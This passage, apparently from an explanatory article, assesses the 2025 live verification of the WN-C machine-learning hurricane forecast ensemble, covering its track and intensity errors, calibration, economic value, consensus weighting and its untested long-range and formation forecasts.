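WN-C's three-day Atlantic forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's two-day forecasts, which had an error of 121 km. This agrees well with the extra day of lead time that Google reports from the earlier tests. At five days, WN-C's advantage disappeared in the Atlantic but was at its largest in the eastern Pacific. Both five-day results are uncertain because they come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

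The results for intensity, in knots, are closer:

| Basin and lead time | WN-C | NHC official | HAFS-A | HAFS-B | Consensus | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 174 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 104 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 8.6 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 157 |
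| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 12.9 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 16.7 | 14.2 | 12.0 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, WN-C was the best individual model up to three days ahead and about as accurate as the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, at least one version of HAFS beat it from 60 hours ahead onwards. WN-C's live intensity forecasts used the old, less accurate tracker until 25 September, so these figures somewhat understate the network's accuracy.

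Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that WN-C was the top model for both track and intensity in both basins, based on preliminary figures from the retired NHC forecaster James Franklin. The final figures support that for track at most lead times, but not for intensity in the eastern Pacific.

Atlantic intensities were unusually hard to predict that year. Forecasters measure difficulty with a simple statistical model that knows only a storm's recent behaviour and how past storms developed. If its error is e_b and a forecast's error is e_f, the skill of the forecast is

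100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Three days ahead, WN-C's error in knots was larger in the Atlantic than in the eastern Pacific, but its skill was higher, at 53 per cent compared with 33 per cent. This is because skill is measured against the simple model, whose error was 31.0 knots in the Atlantic and 19.3 knots in the eastern Pacific.

WN-C's ensemble average was weak at predicting rapid intensification, which occurred 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025. In the preliminary diagram by Cangialosi and colleagues, WN-C did about as well as HWRF, and the official forecasts did better than every model. This weakness is expected of an ensemble average, because averaging smooths out a sharp rise that only some members predict. The diagram does not test the probabilities from WN-C's individual members.

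#### How independent is the verification?

John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who helped write the Center's verification report, also co-wrote the WN-C paper, as did Franklin. However, the Center's scoring rules are older than WN-C, and anyone can repeat the calculation from the forecasts and storm records. An anonymous referee of the paper had separately evaluated the live forecasts and found that their probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification were better than those of existing models. The ECMWF team behind AIFS-TC, a rival system, also found WN-C's live intensity forecasts strong.

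The official forecasts aren't an independent benchmark either. Forecasters had WN-C's output in 2025, and it probably made their forecasts more accurate. WN-C also missed the start of the season, and the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

### Does the spread match the errors?

Alet and colleagues check whether the ensemble members differ as much as they should by dividing the members' typical spread by the typical error of the ensemble's average. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident.

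The measured error is first corrected for the limited number of ensemble members. If the typical spread is 100 km, chance alone moves the average of 50 members by about 100 / √50, or 14 km. A measured error of 101 km then corresponds to an error of 100 km for a very large ensemble, because 101² − 14² is about 100².

The safer reading is that WN-C has smaller track errors than ENS but similar calibration, meaning that its spread matches its errors about as well as ENS's spread matches its own. The paper's first draft also called the calibration similar, but the sentence after that implied WN-C's was better, and it was reworded after a referee noticed.

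The ratio is an average over all forecasts, so it can be 1 even if the ensemble is too narrow for difficult storms and too wide for easy ones. The evaluation therefore also uses the energy score, which extends the CRPS from single quantities to positions. It is calculated separately for each forecast, so too much spread in one storm doesn't offset too little in another.

Reliability is a more direct test for a user. The researchers group all forecasts of an event, such as hurricane-force wind, into probability bands 10 percentage points wide and check how often the event happened. If the forecasts in a band average 30 per cent, the event should have happened 30 per cent of the time. Alet and colleagues report that WN-C's track probabilities are more reliable than those of ENS and GenCast, and that its wind probabilities are more reliable than those of ENS. They tested forecasts made 3, 5,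 7 and 10 days ahead. GenCast doesn't predict wind radii, so the wind comparison excludes it.

Reliability alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If a forecaster gave every town its long-term average chance of a hurricane every day, the forecasts would be perfectly reliable, but they wouldn't help anyone decide when to evacuate.

### What 1,000 members add

With N members, chance produces a typical error in a forecast probability p of

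√(p(1 − p) / N)

For a probability of 80 per cent, as in the Melissa forecast, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 50 members and 1.3 points with 1,000. Few decisions depend on that difference. For a probability of 1 per cent, the standard error with 50 members is 1.4 points, which is larger than the probability itself, and with 1,000 members it is 0.3 points. The larger ensemble is therefore mainly useful to people who would act on a small risk.

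Alet and colleagues measure this benefit with relative economic value, which compares what a user spends with and without the forecast:

(cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

A value of 1 means the forecast is as good as a perfect one, and a value of 0 means it is no better than a fixed policy based on the long-term average.

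Suppose a harbour can protect its boats for $1,000 and would otherwise lose $1 million in a hurricane. Over 10,000 forecasts, there are 50 hurricanes. Without a forecast, the cheapest policy is to protect the boats every time, at a cost of $10 million. A perfect forecast would reduce the cost to $50,000. The table compares two imperfect forecasts.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Times the harbour protects its boats | 1,000 | 1,500 |
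| Hurricanes missed | 3 | 1 |
| Total cost | $4 million | $2.5 million |
| Relative economic value | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Forecast B is worth more despite its additional false alarms, because a miss costs this harbour as much as 1,000 precautions. The harbour should therefore act whenever the chance of a hurricane is above 0.1 per cent. A 50-member ensemble is too small to represent such a chance, since each member counts for 2 per cent. With 1,000 members, each counts for 0.1 per cent.

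In the reported results, 1,000 members at seven days provide more value than 50 members at five days for users with this ratio of cost to loss. Adding members to the ensemble gains these users two days of lead time without changing the network. This is an extreme case, and users whose precautions cost a tenth or a third of the possible loss should expect a much smaller gain.

The method also somewhat overstates the value of every ensemble, because the value reported for each ratio is the highest across all possible probability thresholds. A real harbour master has to choose a threshold before the season, without knowing which will work best.

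### WN-C as part of the consensus

NHC forecasters rarely rely on one model and already use averages of several. To test whether WN-C improves these averages, the authors added its ensemble average to the Center's standard consensus as a single model. One referee wrote that this greatly improved the consensus for both track and intensity. The intensity forecasts improve up to five days ahead. The authors had written six days in the first draft and corrected it after the same referee pointed out the mistake.

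Whether the new consensus is better than WN-C alone depends on the weights. Two days ahead in the Atlantic in 2025, WN-C's track error was 77 km and that of the standard consensus was 111 km. If two forecasts have typical errors a and b, with a correlation of r between them, and the first has the weight w, the error of their average is

√(w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab)

If the correlation is 0.5, equal weights give a combined error of about 82 km, which is much better than the old consensus but slightly worse than WN-C alone. The best weight for WN-C is 83 per cent, which lowers the error to 75 km. A plain average of several models gives WN-C much less weight than that.

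Forecasters can easily improve the consensus by adding WN-C, but in a season like 2025, when WN-C was the best track model, a plain average would dilute its forecasts with less accurate ones. A weighted consensus could avoid this if WN-C's lead is stable enough from year to year to justify a large weight. However, a large weight would also make the consensus less accurate when WN-C fails, which is a good reason for caution after one live season.

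### Beyond five days, and before a storm exists

WN-C forecasts 15 days ahead, but one referee found little evidence in the paper for cyclone forecasts beyond five. The authors explained in the *Peer Review File* that the limits differ from test to test:

| Test | Longest lead time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors, with HAFS | About 5 days | HAFS forecasts end |
| Average errors, without HAFS | About 7 days | Few cyclones last longer |
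| Strike and wind probabilities | 10 days | ENS cyclone tracks end |
| General weather | 15 days | End of the forecast |

The intensity comparison with GenCast includes 1,157 forecasts made one day ahead but only 211 made seven days ahead. Many of these forecasts share a storm with others and tend to be accurate or inaccurate together, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

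Long-lived storms are scarce, but the ten-day limit is partly a choice. ENS tracks end at day 10, so later forecasts can't be compared with ENS, but the authors could still have compared WN-C's strike probabilities for days 10 to 15 with the long-term average for each place and season. Nobody has yet shown that its cyclone forecasts have any value in the last five days of their range. Some value is plausible, since the model remains better than ENS at forecasting general weather out to 15 days.

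Forecasts that far ahead are mostly about storms that haven't formed yet, and the researchers did not test formation separately. Besides the noisy records, they mentioned that some NHC forecasters had asked them not to rely on the Center's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists, so that the model's assessment would be independent.

The Center tests its own formation forecasts every year despite the noise. It counts a storm as formed when it first appears as a tropical cyclone in the final record. In 2025 it issued 664 formation forecasts for the Atlantic, each giving the chance that a particular area of disturbed weather would become a cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, but that the seven-day forecasts were too low when they gave a chance of 10 to 30 per cent. Researchers could score WN-C on the same disturbances by counting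 the members in which each disturbance becomes a cyclone.

The Center published its full report on 2025 at the end of March 2026. If it follows the same schedule, its scores for 2026, the first season with 1,000 members, will appear in spring 2027.
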